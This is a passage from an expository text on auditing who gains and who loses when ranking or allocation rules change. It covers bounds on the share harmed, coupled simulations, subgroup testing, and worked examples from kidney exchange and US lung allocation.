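The rule that is best for the overall average leaves the lowest quarter with 14.6 per cent less than the rule that is best for them. Choosing the second rule reduces the overall average by only 5.4 per cent. Fan and colleagues conclude that policymakers who want greater equality should target a small fraction, such as the lowest 25 or 30 per cent. The percentages make the trade look better than it is, however, because the lowest quarter gains $78 per person while the average over everyone falls by $900. Whether the lowest quarter loses under the first rule also depends on the baseline, since that rule raises their earnings by $76 compared with offering training to nobody.

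These estimates are also imprecise. The 95 per cent interval for the $531 estimate runs from $439 to $622, and a more conservative method that allows for several equally good rules gives $146 to $915. Estimates of W_α become less stable as α shrinks, because they depend on a smaller part of the sample.

W_α covers whoever is worst off in each case, and these may be different people. In the home help example, the worst-off fifth is Ana under the baseline and Eli under the learned weights. An auditor can cover this gap by also reporting what happened to the people who were worst off under the baseline. W_α is also unaffected by transfers within the bottom group, so moving five hours from Ana to Ben would leave W₀.₄ at 15.

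### How many people lose

Suppose the share of people who get a service rises from 50 to 55 per cent. In every hundred people, five may have gained it and none lost it, or 45 may have lost it, five kept it and 50 others gained it.

If the share served goes from p₀ to p₁, the share who lose, L, cannot exceed p₀, because only people who had the service can lose it. Nor can it exceed 1 − p₁, because everyone who loses it must be among those who go without under the new rule. If service shrinks, at least p₀ − p₁ must lose. Together, these limits give

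max(0, p₀ − p₁) ≤ L ≤ min(p₀, 1 − p₁),

or 0 to 45 per cent in the example.

In *What's the Harm?* (2022), Kallus calls L the "fraction negatively affected" and studies how tightly an experiment can bound it. If each person's outcomes with and without treatment are independent fair coin tosses, the average effect is zero but a quarter of people are worse off. A larger experiment would not reveal this because separate data on the two outcomes do not show how they pair up within individuals, as *Probability of worthwhile effect of monotone-response treatments* (2026) explains.

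Recorded characteristics can narrow the range. Suppose the population has two equal halves. The share of people served falls from 80 to 60 per cent in the first half and rises from 20 to 50 per cent in the second, so the overall share still rises from 50 to 55 per cent.

| | p₀ | p₁ | Smallest share who lose | Largest share who lose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half | 80% | 60% | 20% | 40% |
| Second half | 20% | 50% | 0% | 20% |
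| Everyone | 50% | 55% | 10% | 30% |

The last row averages the bounds for the two halves, which gives 10 to 30 per cent instead of 0 to 45. More generally, if p₀(x) and p₁(x) are the chances of service for people with characteristics x, the bounds are the population averages of max(0, p₀(x) − p₁(x)) and min(p₀(x), 1 − p₁(x)). Kallus proves that no method can narrow them further without more data or assumptions. *Estimation of Treatment Harm Rate via Partitioning* (2025) shows that sorting people into suitable classes by their predicted chances can give bounds as tight as those that use every recorded characteristic.

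Kallus tested the method on a French experiment that gave unemployed people standard benefits, counselling from a public agency or counselling from private firms, and recorded whether they found work within six months. Replacing private counselling with public counselling would have slightly raised the share who did. The lower limit on the share harmed was zero until Kallus included personal characteristics, which raised it above zero even after allowing for sampling error. The change would therefore have kept some people from finding work in that time. The method cannot identify them, but Kallus suggests looking first at people whose predicted benefit is zero or negative.

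The result depends on which characteristics the auditor has data on. In *Treatment Effect Risk*, Kallus analysed the same change and found that it could harm a substantial part of the population. The analysis detected no significant risk when it used only age, dropping out of high school, African national origin and living in the Paris region. An audit with data on too few characteristics can therefore miss harm because it can't distinguish the people who lose from those who gain.

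Some analysts get a single answer by adding an assumption. *Structured Payment in Pawnshop Borrowing* (2026) first calculates limits on how many borrowers would pay less under a mandatory payment structure. It then considers rank invariance, the assumption that everyone keeps the same rank under both policies. This replaces the limits with an exact distribution of gains and losses. For the five people receiving home help, rank invariance would imply that nobody's hours changed. The assumption is especially unsuitable for auditing a ranking system, because the system's purpose is to change people's ranks.

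The range narrows to a single value, with no assumption needed, if recorded characteristics completely determine at least one of the two outcomes for everyone. Rankings meet this condition when both rules are fixed formulas and the outcome is a place in a single round, so replaying that round gives the exact number of people displaced. The range matters for later outcomes, such as whether a patient survives or an applicant finds work.

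### What coupled runs add

Coupled runs produce both outcomes for each simulated person, so the auditor can count the losers. The count depends on how the two runs share their random draws. Suppose everyone has a 50 per cent chance of service under the baseline and a 55 per cent chance under the learned weights. In each run, the program serves a person if a random number between 0 and 1 falls below the person's chance in that run.

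| Random number in the second run | Served under baseline | Served under learned weights | Share who lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as in the first | 50% | 55% | 0% |
| Independent of the first | 50% | 55% | 22.5% |
| 1 minus the first | 50% | 55% | 45% |

All three versions fit the same totals equally well, so the auditor can't use totals to tell which is right and has to argue from how the process works. Sharing a draw makes sense for events that the rule cannot influence, such as when a donor dies or how ill Ben is when he joins the list. It is harder to justify for Ben's recovery if the two rules give him different kidneys, because someone who would recover well with one might not with the other.

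The size of the losses depends on the same assumption. Kallus gives an example in which both outcomes follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 and have a correlation of ρ. If the averages are equal, outcomes for the worst-affected tenth change by an average of −1.75 × √(2 − 2ρ). This is a loss of 2.47 when ρ is 0, 0.78 when ρ is 0.9 and nothing when ρ is 1, although the distribution of outcomes under each rule is the same in all three cases.

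Coupling narrows the range most credibly when chance enters mainly through events outside the rule's control. The auditor should report the coupled figure together with the limits. Reporting how each person's chance of service changes is also useful, because that comparison needs no coupling. If Ben gets a place in 60 per cent of baseline runs and 40 per cent of runs with the learned weights, his chance has fallen by 20 percentage points, however the program shared its random numbers.

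### Choosing the groups

The characteristics the weights use are a good starting point because they explain how people lose. For example, an auditor who splits applicants by need and waiting time will find others who lost their places for the same reason as Ben.

The auditor also has to check characteristics that the weights do not use, such as race, sex, language or region, because these may correlate with the inputs, as race did in the mortgage study.

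Checking one characteristic at a time is not enough. Suppose 1,000 people apply for 500 places, and an auditor compares places under the baseline with places under the learned weights:

| | Under 65 | 65 and over | All ages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Town | 250 → 230 (of 500 people) | 150 → 170 (of 300) | 400 → 400 (of 800) |
| Countryside | 50 → 70 (of 100) | 50 → 30 (of 100) | 100 → 100 (of 200) |
| Everyone | 300 → 300 (of 600) | 200 → 200 (of 400) | 500 → 500 (of 1,000) |

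Town and countryside each keep the same number of places, and so do the younger and older applicants. But older people in the countryside lose two-fifths of theirs. Michael Kearns and colleagues named this problem in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (2017), after the practice of drawing electoral districts to favour a party. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) gives their stricter standard: for every group c in a large collection of combinations, the rate of favourable decisions inside the group may differ from the rate outside it by at most ε,

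max over c of |P(favourable | in c) − P(favourable | not in c)| ≤ ε.

To adapt this to an audit of two rules, the auditor can replace the rates with changes in rates.

The number of possible groups grows quickly with the number of characteristics. Ten yes-or-no characteristics, each of which can be yes, no or unspecified, produce 59,048 groups besides the whole population. Kearns and colleagues proved that checking a rich collection of groups is as hard as a learning problem with no known efficient solution in the worst case, although standard machine-learning methods often work in practice.

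Corrections also need to be checked for whom they disadvantage. *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (2025) found that a widely used correction can narrow the gap on one characteristic while shifting the harm to groups defined by a combination of several.

### Searching for groups nobody named

Some groups that lose may have no familiar name. *Efficient Discovery of Heterogeneous Treatment Effects in Randomized Experiments* (McFowland, Somanchi and Neill, 2018) introduces a search for them called Treatment Effect Subset Scan. It compares treated people with untreated people who have the same recorded characteristics, and looks for the combination of characteristics for which the treated people's outcomes are most unexpected. Because it compares whole distributions of outcomes, it can find a group in which some people do much better and others much worse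 while the average stays the same.

McFowland and colleagues used data from a Tennessee experiment with class sizes to test a scan that searches for affected groups. One option in the experiment was to add a teacher's aide to a regular class, which researchers had generally considered ineffective. The scan found a group of pupils whom the aide may have affected. It controls the risk of reporting a group when the treatment affected nobody. Decision trees, a common alternative, split a population by one characteristic at a time. McFowland and colleagues argue that trees can miss a small, strongly affected group because they are fitted to the whole population.

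*Differential Subgroup Discovery* (2026) presents a newer method that recovered hidden groups better than its competitors in artificial data. The hidden group made up 30 per cent of the sample in that test, so we can infer little about how well the method would find a group of 1 per cent.

An auditor with coupled runs has a simpler option, because the simulation already labels the people who lose. The auditor can train a short decision tree to predict that label. The tree might pick out a group such as "waited over three years and need below 0.6", which includes people like Ben. The auditor must then measure the group's loss on applicants the search did not use, because luck inflates the largest apparent loss just as it inflates the score of the best-looking policy.

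### How large a gap chance alone produces

Suppose a service tosses a coin to decide whether each of 1,000 people gets a place. No group has an advantage, but the rates at which groups get places will still differ by chance. The table shows the average gap between the highest and lowest rates as an auditor divides the same 1,000 people into more groups.

| Number of groups | People in each | Average gap between highest and lowest |
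|---|---|---|
| 2 | 500 | 2.5 points |
| 5 | 200 | 8 points |
| 10 | 100 | 15 points |
| 20 | 50 | 26 points |
| 40 | 25 | 43 points |

In a fair lottery with 20 groups, the luckiest group will typically have a rate of about 63 per cent and the unluckiest about 37. An auditor who reported only this 26-point gap would make the lottery look seriously biased.

Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, found this upward bias in all six summary measures of group differences that they examined, including the gap between the highest and lowest groups, the average distance from the mean, and the variance. The variance is the easiest to correct. If group k has a true rate μ_k and the standard error of its measured rate Y_k is σ_k, then for K groups

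expected variance of the Y_k = variance of the μ_k + (1/K) Σ_k σ_k².

The auditor estimates the last term and subtracts it. For the 20 groups above, the expected variance of the measured rates is 0.005, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 7 percentage points. The correction is 0.5 × 0.5 / 50 = 0.005, which leaves zero, the true variance.

Margins of error need a further correction. Analysts often estimate them by bootstrapping, which means repeatedly drawing new samples from the existing data. Each new sample adds its own noise to the noise in the original. For a rate Y in a group of n people, Lum and colleagues therefore replace the single correction, which subtracts Y(1 − Y)/n, with a double correction, which subtracts 2Y(1 − Y)/n − Y(1 − Y)/n². They tested this on 100 simulated groups of 50 people with identical true rates. The 95 per cent intervals contained the true variance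 of zero 99.7 per cent of the time with the double correction, but never with the single correction or with none.

The difference affected their conclusions about real data. They trained a model to predict which people in US census records earned more than $50,000, then measured how often it recognised high earners in each group. The uncorrected intervals indicated definite differences by age and race. With the double correction, the intervals included zero, so the data were consistent with equal performance but did not prove it. The variance also averages over groups, so a low value can hide one small group for which the model performs very badly.

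Running the simulation more often removes only part of the noise. If the model is right, thousands of runs can show almost exactly how the two rules would treat the 50 people in a group, but not whether the next 50 people from that group will resemble them.

### Testing many groups

If an auditor tests 58 groups at the usual 5 per cent level and no group really differs, about three will still appear to differ. If the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 95 per cent.

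In *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, Cherian and Candès (2023) audited COMPAS, a program that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. They examined 58 groups formed from race, sex and age in records of 6,781 people. Their method flagged a group if the share of its non-reoffenders wrongly rated high-risk was at least 5 percentage points above average. They aimed to keep the false discovery rate, the expected share of flags that are wrong, at 10 per cent.

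The standard for certifying that a group is doing acceptably is stricter than the one for flagging it for review, because wrongly certifying a group as safe is worse than wrongly flagging it. All the limits for all the groups must hold together with, say, 95 per cent confidence. As a result, the limits for small groups can be so wide that certification fails even if nothing is wrong.

*Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) shows how to interpret many weak results together. The audit measured how an algorithm responded to demographic signals from different types of user. Of 252 effects, 26 were significant at the 5 per cent level, about twice the 13 expected by chance. The effects were near zero when pooled over all users, but a joint test rejected the hypothesis that the algorithm responded the same way to every type of user. Some differences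 are therefore probably real, but the list of 26 doesn't show which ones.

For very small groups, even the margins of error are unreliable. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) warns against bootstrapped intervals when samples are extremely small. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) recommends calling such groups "unresolved" and publishing their size, the interval and the smallest effect the audit could have detected. If an auditor suspects harm, the paper suggests looking at other evidence, such as which features the system uses and how staff apply it. Reporting small groups this way is better than dropping them from the results, which would hide the people the auditor knows least about.

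### A model results table

The table below reports on the 1,000 applicants from town and countryside. The share who lose comes from coupled runs, with everyone in the group as the denominator. The possible range uses only the two service rates in that row. If a share l of a group of n people lose and a share g gain, the standard error of the change is

√{[l + g − (g − l)²] / n}.

The bottom of the table lists two more groups. A search identified the first, and its figures come from a separate sample of applicants. The second is people who need an interpreter. Because the table tests ten groups, a loss or gain counts as a finding only if its p-value is below 0.005, which is 0.05 divided by ten.

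| Group | People | Served: baseline → learned weights | Change in points (95% interval) | Share who lose | Possible range | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 1,000 | 50% → 50% | 0 (fixed number of places) | 10% | 0–50% | 100 people displaced |
| Town | 800 | 50% → 50% | 0 (−3 to +3) | 9% | 0–50% | No clear net change |
| Countryside | 200 | 50% → 50% | 0 (−8 to +8) | 15% | 0–50% | No clear net change |
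| Under 65 | 600 | 50% → 50% | 0 (−3 to +3) | 9% | 0–50% | No clear net change |
| 65 and over | 400 | 50% → 50% | 0 (−5 to +5) | 11% | 0–50% | No clear net change |
| Town, under 65 | 500 | 50% → 46% | −4 (−7 to −1) | 10% | 4–50% | Unresolved |
| Town, 65 and over | 300 | 50% → 57% | +7 (+2 to +12) | 7% | 0–43% | Unresolved |
| Countryside, under 65 | 100 | 50% → 70% | +20 (+10 to +30) | 5% | 0–30% | Gain |
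| Countryside, 65 and over | 100 | 50% → 30% | −20 (−30 to −10) | 25% | 20–50% | Loss |
| Long wait, moderate need (found by search) | 80 | 75% → 43% | −33 (−44 to −21) | 35% | 33–58% | Loss |
| Needs an interpreter | 12 | 50% → 42% | −8 (too few for a reliable interval) | 17% | 8–50% | Unresolved |

A looser standard, such as a false discovery rate of 10 per cent, would also flag both town groups. For the 12 people who need an interpreter, the audit would probably miss any change smaller than about 40 points.

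## Worked example: kidney exchange with weights from a survey

Many people who need a kidney know a willing donor whose blood or tissue type is incompatible with theirs. A kidney exchange matches these patients so that they can swap donors. In *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020) asked members of the public which patients should come first, turned the answers into scores, and simulated an exchange that used those scores. The study has the same parts as an audit, though they did not call it one.

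### Why ties arise

In the simplest swap, two donors each give a kidney to the other's patient. Exchanges also arrange cycles of three or four pairs. Longer cycles are impractical because all the operations have to happen at the same time, so that no donor can back out after their own patient has received a kidney.

Software searches for the *matching*, or set of swaps, that gives the most patients a kidney. Several matchings often tie. Suppose Ana has blood type A and a donor with type B, while Ben and Cy both have type B and donors with type A. Ana can swap donors with Ben or with Cy. Either way, two patients get kidneys and the third does not.

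In *Fair integer programming under dichotomous and cardinal preferences*, Demeulemeester, Goossens and colleagues (2023) simulated pools of 70 patient-donor pairs. On average, 29.5 pairs (about 42 per cent) belonged to some of the largest possible matchings but not to others, so whether their patients got a kidney depended on how the software broke the tie.

Freedman and colleagues' baseline gives every patient a score of 1 and leaves the software to break ties. In the US exchange, a committee instead sets weights for considerations such as whether the patient has ever donated an organ. The study therefore measures the effect of ranking patients by profile compared with not ranking them, but it does not show who would gain or lose if the profile scores replaced the committee's policy.

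Candidates with equal scores can still have unequal chances of being selected. Demeulemeester and colleagues give the example of a school with three places and five applicants, two of them twins who will only come together. A lottery could give each child a 60 per cent chance, but two widely used commercial solvers always admit the three single children. Chang, Khare and Shmoys (2026), in *Optimizing for Fairness in Generalized Kidney Exchange*, found a similar problem in 25 pools of 200 pairs drawn from a real exchange's records, where the solver almost never included some pairs that could have been in a largest matching. A lottery designed to raise the lowest chances gave those pairs about one chance in five without reducing the number of transplants. When Chang and colleagues simulated 25 monthly rounds of two-way swaps, the lottery also cut the average wait of matched pairs from 3.71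 to 3.52 rounds, and shuffling the solver's input cut it to 3.53.

Equal scores are still a reasonable baseline for comparing profiles, because the solver has no information about age or drinking. They work less well for individuals, because the solver always includes some patients, who can only lose from a new rule, and always leaves out others, who can only gain. An auditor who wants to know about individuals should break the baseline's ties at random and compare each patient's chance of being matched under the baseline and the new rule.

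### From two surveys to eight scores

Freedman and colleagues first asked 100 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, to name four attributes that a kidney policy ought to consider and four that it ought not to. They named age 80 times as something to consider, health behaviour such as diet or drug use 53 times, and other health problems 44 times. Dependents came fourth with 18, so the researchers kept the first three. The instructions used age as an example, which probably raised its count. The open question also favoured whatever came to mind first. Only nine responses proposed criminal record, but more people might have accepted it if asked directly.

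The researchers then gave each attribute two possible values, which makes eight patient profiles. A new group of 289 people each compared all 28 pairs of profiles, giving 8,092 answers. Participants took seven minutes on average, or about 15 seconds per choice. The researchers fitted a Bradley-Terry model to the pooled answers to get one score per profile.

| Age | Drinking before diagnosis | Other health problems | Comparisons won | Score |
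|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | One drink a month | None | 94% | 1.000 |
| 30 | One drink a month | Skin cancer in remission | 77% | 0.236 |
| 30 | Five drinks a day | None | 63% | 0.103 |
| 70 | One drink a month | None | 56% | 0.070 |
| 30 | Five drinks a day | Skin cancer in remission | 44% | 0.036 |
| 70 | One drink a month | Skin cancer in remission | 36% | 0.024 |
| 70 | Five drinks a day | None | 24% | 0.011 |
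| 70 | Five drinks a day | Skin cancer in remission | 6% | 0.003 |

Freedman and colleagues also estimated a weight for each attribute, but the published list of the resulting scores appears to have some profiles in the wrong rows. In this version of the model, the score for a patient with two drawbacks should be the product of the scores for each drawback alone. For a 30-year-old who drinks heavily and has had cancer, that is 0.291 × 0.132 = 0.038. The list shows 0.089 for this patient and 0.038 for the 70-year-old with neither problem. Swapping three neighbouring pairs of entries makes all eight numbers fit and puts the profiles in the same order as the table above. Cancer then multiplies a patient's score by 0.29, heavy drinking by 0.13 and being 70 by 0.09. The simulations used the scores in the table above, so this doesn't affect their results, but an auditor who reused the published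 list would rank three pairs of profiles the wrong way round.

### Using the scores only to break ties

The simulated exchange optimises twice. It first ignores the scores and finds Q, the largest number of patients who can receive a kidney. It then looks for the matching with the highest total score among those that still serve Q patients:

maximise Σ_c x_c × Σ_{v in c} w(v)

subject to Σ_c x_c × |c| ≥ Q, and Σ_{c containing v} x_c ≤ 1 for every pair v.

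Here x_c is 1 if the exchange carries out cycle c and 0 if it doesn't, |c| is the number of pairs in the cycle, and w(v) is the score of the patient in pair v. The last condition limits each pair to one swap.

Suppose a patient with blood type AB who has a type O donor could join either a cycle of two or a cycle of three. The other patient in the shorter cycle has a score of 1. The other two in the longer cycle are 70-year-olds with scores of 0.070 and 0.024. Adding up scores alone would favour the shorter cycle, and one fewer patient would receive a transplant. The first stage prevents this, so the two-stage rule always picks the longer cycle. Freedman and colleagues limited the use of scores in this way because their respondents had only compared one patient with another, not two patients with three.

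The second stage still adds scores. Suppose two matchings of equal size differ only in two patients. One includes a top-ranked and a bottom-ranked patient, whose scores total 1.003, and the other includes two second-ranked patients, whose scores total 0.472. The rule picks the first, although no respondent considered such a choice.

### Who gained and who lost

On each simulated day, some pairs joined the pool, others left, and the software matched those it could. Each match had a 50 per cent chance of going ahead, because many real matches fail when a late test rules out the transplant or a surgeon declines the organ. Freedman and colleagues ran each rule 20 times over five simulated years.

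Both rules matched about 61.7 per cent of the pairs that joined. The first stage doesn't guarantee equal rates, because who is matched today changes who is available tomorrow. An auditor who looked only at the overall rate would conclude that the scores had no effect.

With equal scores, the exchange matched about 62 per cent of patients whatever their profile. With the learned scores, it matched patients with the highest-scoring profile nearly twice as often as those with the lowest-scoring one. Compared with equal scores, it matched patients with the three highest-scoring profiles substantially more often and those with the three lowest substantially less often.

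Freedman and colleagues had predicted that the scores would mainly affect pairs with hard-to-match blood types, and the simulation confirmed this. These are mostly pairs in which the patient has type O or the donor has type AB. A type O patient can only take a type O kidney, and only a type AB patient can take a type AB kidney, so these pairs either need a kidney that few donors can give or offer one that few patients can take. Among them, patients with high scores gained a lot and those with low scores lost a lot. The exchange matched all other pairs at about the same rate under both rules.

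A 70-year-old heavy drinker therefore loses little if she has type AB blood and a type A donor, because the exchange can match her easily. If she has type O blood and a type A donor, she competes with many similar pairs for few kidneys, and she loses most ties because of her low score. The people who lose most have both a low-scoring profile and a hard-to-match blood type.

As with the older applicants in the countryside, checking only blood type or only profile would hide much of the loss. Since the overall match rate and the rate for easy-to-match pairs barely changed, the average rate for hard-to-match pairs can't have changed much either, so an audit by blood type would find almost no change. An audit by profile would find a loss but understate it. If half the patients with the bottom profile were hard to match, and their rate fell by 30 percentage points while the others' stayed the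 same, the rate for the whole profile would fall by only 15. Respondents had no hint of this pattern, because the survey questions never mentioned blood type.

We can't tell from the study how many people the scores displaced, because the runs were not coupled. Freedman and colleagues mention that slightly different pairs entered the pool under each rule. Even some patients with the top profile may have missed out on a kidney they would have received under the baseline.

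### The order matters more than the numbers

The gaps between the scores reflect how much respondents agreed rather than how strongly they felt, so Freedman and colleagues tested whether the gaps mattered by replacing the scores with evenly spaced ones in the same order, from 1 down to 0.993. The match rates for each profile hardly changed. Other sets of scores with the same order also made little difference.

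This makes sense for a rule that only breaks ties. If two matchings differ in one patient, as with Ben and Cy, only the order of the two scores counts. The gaps between scores matter when matchings differ in two or more patients. In the earlier example, the evenly spaced scores give the top and bottom patients a total of 1.993 and the two second-ranked patients 1.998, which reverses the decision. Such reversals had little effect on the match rates, but some individuals may still have gained or lost from them. The finding wouldn't apply to an exchange that maximised total score from the start, because a large enough gap could then outweigh an extra transplant.

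For an audit of a tie-breaking rule, getting the order right therefore matters more than estimating each score precisely. The order is least certain in the middle of the ranking. The scores of 0.103 and 0.070 imply that about 60 per cent of respondents would choose a healthy 30-year-old who drinks heavily over a healthy 70-year-old who rarely drinks. If Cy is the 30-year-old and Ben the 70-year-old, the rule breaks every tie between them in Cy's favour.

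Different judges can rank the profiles differently. Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2025), in *Who Gets the Kidney?*, gave the same 28 comparisons to several language models. All the models agreed with the 289 people on the top two and bottom two profiles, but many gave drinking more weight than age. If drinking always takes priority over age, as it did for Llama-3.3-70B, the healthy young heavy drinker drops from third to fifth, behind both 70-year-olds who rarely drink. An exchange that took its scores from such a model would give the kidney to Ben instead of Cy.

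### How far the results carry

Freedman and colleagues present the method as a proof of concept and advise against using these scores in a real exchange. The respondents were online workers who may not represent the public and who had no expert advice on matters such as the outlook for someone whose skin cancer is in remission. A real process would also have to involve patients, donors and hospital staff.

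Real patients also don't fall into eight types. The survey gives no score for a 50-year-old, and drawing a straight line between the scores for ages 30 and 70 could misrepresent what people think. In *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, 2025), 10 of 20 people interviewed about kidney allocation used thresholds or other non-linear rules. For instance, someone might treat everyone under 60 alike and count age heavily after that.

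Respondents answered only once, and people don't always give the same answer twice. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people to make the same kidney choices repeatedly over two weeks. People departed from their usual answer about 10 to 18 per cent of the time when the choice was controversial, but very rarely when it wasn't. A larger study, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), *Moral Change or Noise?*, found an average of 6 to 20 per cent, depending on the scenario. If these changes are random, they narrow the gaps between pooled scores more than they change their order, so they should have little effect on this exchange. If people change their minds in a consistent direction after more thought, the order could change.

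The study also simulated the pool, modelling its characteristics on the US exchange where data allowed and otherwise on the general population. Freedman and colleagues expect the pattern to hold in real pools, which is plausible because the mechanism is simple, but the size of the effect would depend on how many pairs are hard to match. The study counts matches rather than years of life. An unmatched patient may still receive a kidney from a deceased donor, although transplants from living donors typically have better outcomes, as Freedman (2017) notes in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Incorporate Human Values*, the thesis in which the method began.

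### Keeping the disagreement in the weights

A single set of scores turns a 60 to 40 split among respondents into a rule that favours the same patient every time. *Aligning with Heterogeneous Preferences for Kidney Exchange* (Freedman, 2020) instead uses the same survey answers to estimate how the weights on age, drinking and cancer vary across the population. Whenever a pair joins the pool, the program draws a set of weights at random from that distribution and uses it to rank the patients who could receive that donor's kidney. The draw represents a random member of the surveyed population, not the donor's own views. The exchange still maximises the number of matches first.

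Freedman ran three rules 50 times each over five simulated years. Each rule matched about 62 per cent of pairs. The table gives the average rank of the matched patients' profiles in the orders produced by the sampled weights, from 1 (most preferred) to 8 (least preferred).

| Rule for breaking ties | Average rank (median run) | Match rates by profile |
|---|---|---|
| Equal scores | 4.06 | About the same for every profile |
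| One set of learned scores | 3.66 | Almost all patients with the top profile matched |
| Sampled weights | 3.24 | Between the other two rules |

Freedman concludes that sampling satisfies people's preferences better. But the comparison favours that rule because it ranks patients by the same sampled weights that the measure uses, while the other two rules don't use them. The measure also describes how well the outcome suits the people who judged the patients, and doesn't account for patients who go without a kidney. Part of the sampled variation comes from a random error that the program adds to each patient's score, rather than from differences in values.

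The match rates are better evidence of what changes for the people who lose. Sampling leaves smaller gaps between profiles than a single set of scores does, without reducing the total number of matches. Ben now wins some of his ties with Cy, because some of the sampled weights rank him first. A patient with the bottom profile gains less against one with the top profile, because nearly all respondents preferred the top profile. However, two patients with identical profiles and blood types can fare differently because of the weights the program happened to draw.

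With sampling, Ben is no longer certain to lose to Cy, so an auditor should report the change in Ben's chance of a match. Freedman gives results by profile but not by blood type. The remaining losses probably still fall on hard-to-match pairs, because the three rules differ only in how they break ties, and most of the ties that matter are between those pairs.

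## Worked example: lung allocation in the United States, 2020 to 2026

Freedman and colleagues used their kidney scores only in simulations, but since March 2023 the US has ranked real lung patients by a score whose weights were initially based on a survey. We can therefore compare the forecast of who would gain and lose with what happened.

The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN) sets the national rules for allocating organs, and its lung committee drafts those for lungs. Stewart and colleagues' study had shown the committee how heavily the old zones weighted distance relative to medical need. The committee wanted a single score that would weigh distance against need without sharp boundaries.

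In 2020, almost 200 people compared the criteria two at a time, using the analytic hierarchy process. After long discussions, the committee turned the results into candidate weights, and it finally adopted a set that totals 100 points. Expected survival over the next year without a transplant counts for 25 points, and so does expected survival over five years with one. Being under 18 is worth 20, and being close to the donor, called "placement efficiency", is worth up to 10. Blood type, height, antibodies and having been a living donor get 5 points each. The committee chose these round numbers, so if the weights disadvantage a group, an auditor can't attribute that to the survey alone.

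### Six sets of weights

Before choosing the weights, the committee asked for a simulation. *Continuous distribution simulations for lung transplant* (Wey, Miller and colleagues, 2021) compared six sets of weights with the rules then in force. The simulation used the records of candidates who were waiting at the start of 2018 or joined the list by the end of 2019, with ten runs for each set. Each set gave placement efficiency a weight of 10, 15 or 20 per cent, and counted survival without a transplant either the same as survival after one (1:1) or twice as much (2:1).

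| Rules | Deaths on the waiting list (range over ten runs) | Median distance from donor, nautical miles |
|---|---|---|
| In force in 2021 | 435 (419–449) | 195 |
| 10% efficiency, 1:1 (adopted) | 260 (251–270) | 353 |
| 15% efficiency, 1:1 | 269 (253–284) | 283 |
| 20% efficiency, 1:1 | 280 (269–293) | 236 |
| 10% efficiency, 2:1 | 231 (220–240) | 345 |
| 15% efficiency, 2:1 | 236 (221–249) | 288 |
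| 20% efficiency, 2:1 | 247 (239–254) | 245 |

The number of transplants stayed between 5,056 and 5,102. Every new set cut deaths by more than a third because it sent more lungs to the sickest patients, wherever they were.

The committee chose the 1:1 ratio, although 2:1 would have saved about 29 more people on the waiting list at the same efficiency weight, and the ranges for those two sets do not overlap. The case for 1:1 is that lungs should go to people who will live longer with them. But the simulation could only follow patients for two years after a transplant, and over that period the sets looked alike. It could not show any gain in five-year survival, which the weights were meant to reward.

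Wey and colleagues also broke the results down by group, in far more detail than most evaluations of value-trained systems:

| Characteristic | Transplant rate rose | Transplant rate fell |
|---|---|---|
| Age | Under 18; 18 to 49 (modestly) | 65 and over |
| Blood type | O | A, B and AB |
| Old medical score | 60 and over | 35 to 49 |
| Ethnicity (most sets) | Latino | White |
| Diagnosis | Mainly cystic fibrosis | Mainly pulmonary fibrosis; pulmonary vascular disease |

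Candidates shorter than 158 cm also got transplants at a higher rate, and their deaths fell by nearly half. Differences between regions narrowed. Deaths fell in every age group and did not rise in any region. This was a strong argument for the reform, even to groups whose transplant rates were falling.

A group's transplant rate can fall even if the group keeps all its transplants, because the rate is the number of transplants divided by the total time patients spend waiting. Under the adopted weights, the rate for the whole population fell from 1.77 to 1.60 per patient-year, although the number of transplants rose by eight. Less urgent patients were waiting longer, which added about 11 per cent to the total waiting time. An auditor looking for displaced people therefore needs the counts as well as the rates.

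*Changes in Lung Allocation* (Lease, 2021) presented the proposal mainly through its overall results: 260 deaths instead of 435, almost the same share of patients dying within two years of a transplant, and a median distance of 353 nautical miles instead of 195. The slides also listed less variation in access by blood type as a benefit, but that result came from a mistake.

### The missing blood type check

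As with kidneys, patients with blood type O can normally accept lungs only from type O donors. Patients with type A or B can also accept lungs from their own type, and those with type AB can accept any type. The real matching system removes incompatible candidates before ranking the rest, but the 2021 simulation did not, so its type O patients could receive lungs from donors of any blood type.

*Modify Lung Allocation by Blood Type* (Swanner, 2023) gives the number of donors in 2019 whose lungs patients of each blood type could accept. Of 2,751 donors, type O patients could accept lungs from 1,375, type B from 1,698, type A from 2,367 and type AB from all of them. Leaving out the blood type check therefore doubled the supply for type O patients and increased it by 62 per cent for B and 16 per cent for A, with no change for AB.

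SRTR ran the simulation. Its usual safeguard is to compare a simulated policy with a simulated baseline, but that probably failed here. The old rules generally put patients with the donor's blood type first, which would have kept most incompatible patients from getting the lungs even without a compatibility check, but the new score had no such preference.

Some of the simulator's other forecasts were accurate. It gave a median distance of 195 nautical miles under the old rules, and the real figure just before the change was 193. For the new score it gave 353, and an analysis of the first four months found 359. Someone who tested the simulator only on distance would have had good reason to trust it. A table of simulated transplants by donor and recipient blood type would have made the error obvious.

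The error also influenced the weights. According to Swanner, the committee considered giving type O patients more priority. It decided against this because the simulation showed them gaining under all six sets of weights, and more points seemed likely to disadvantage everyone else.

As a result, type O patients got very little from the 5 points assigned to blood type. The score converts p, the share of donors a patient cannot accept, into a rating with a steep curve:

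rating = (100^p − 1) / 99.

For type O, p is 0.50 and the rating is 0.091, so these patients receive 0.455 of the 5 points. The curve was steep so that only patients who can accept almost no donors would get large boosts, and the committee used the same curve for antibodies and height. Some patients' antibodies rule out nearly all donors, but no blood type rules out more than half, so nobody could receive more than a tenth of the points that the policy listed for blood type.

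### What happened after the launch

The new score took effect on 9 March 2023. The committee had decided to monitor transplants by blood type, and the first report, in July, covered the three months before and after the change. Transplants for type O patients fell from 308 to 276, while those for every other type rose.

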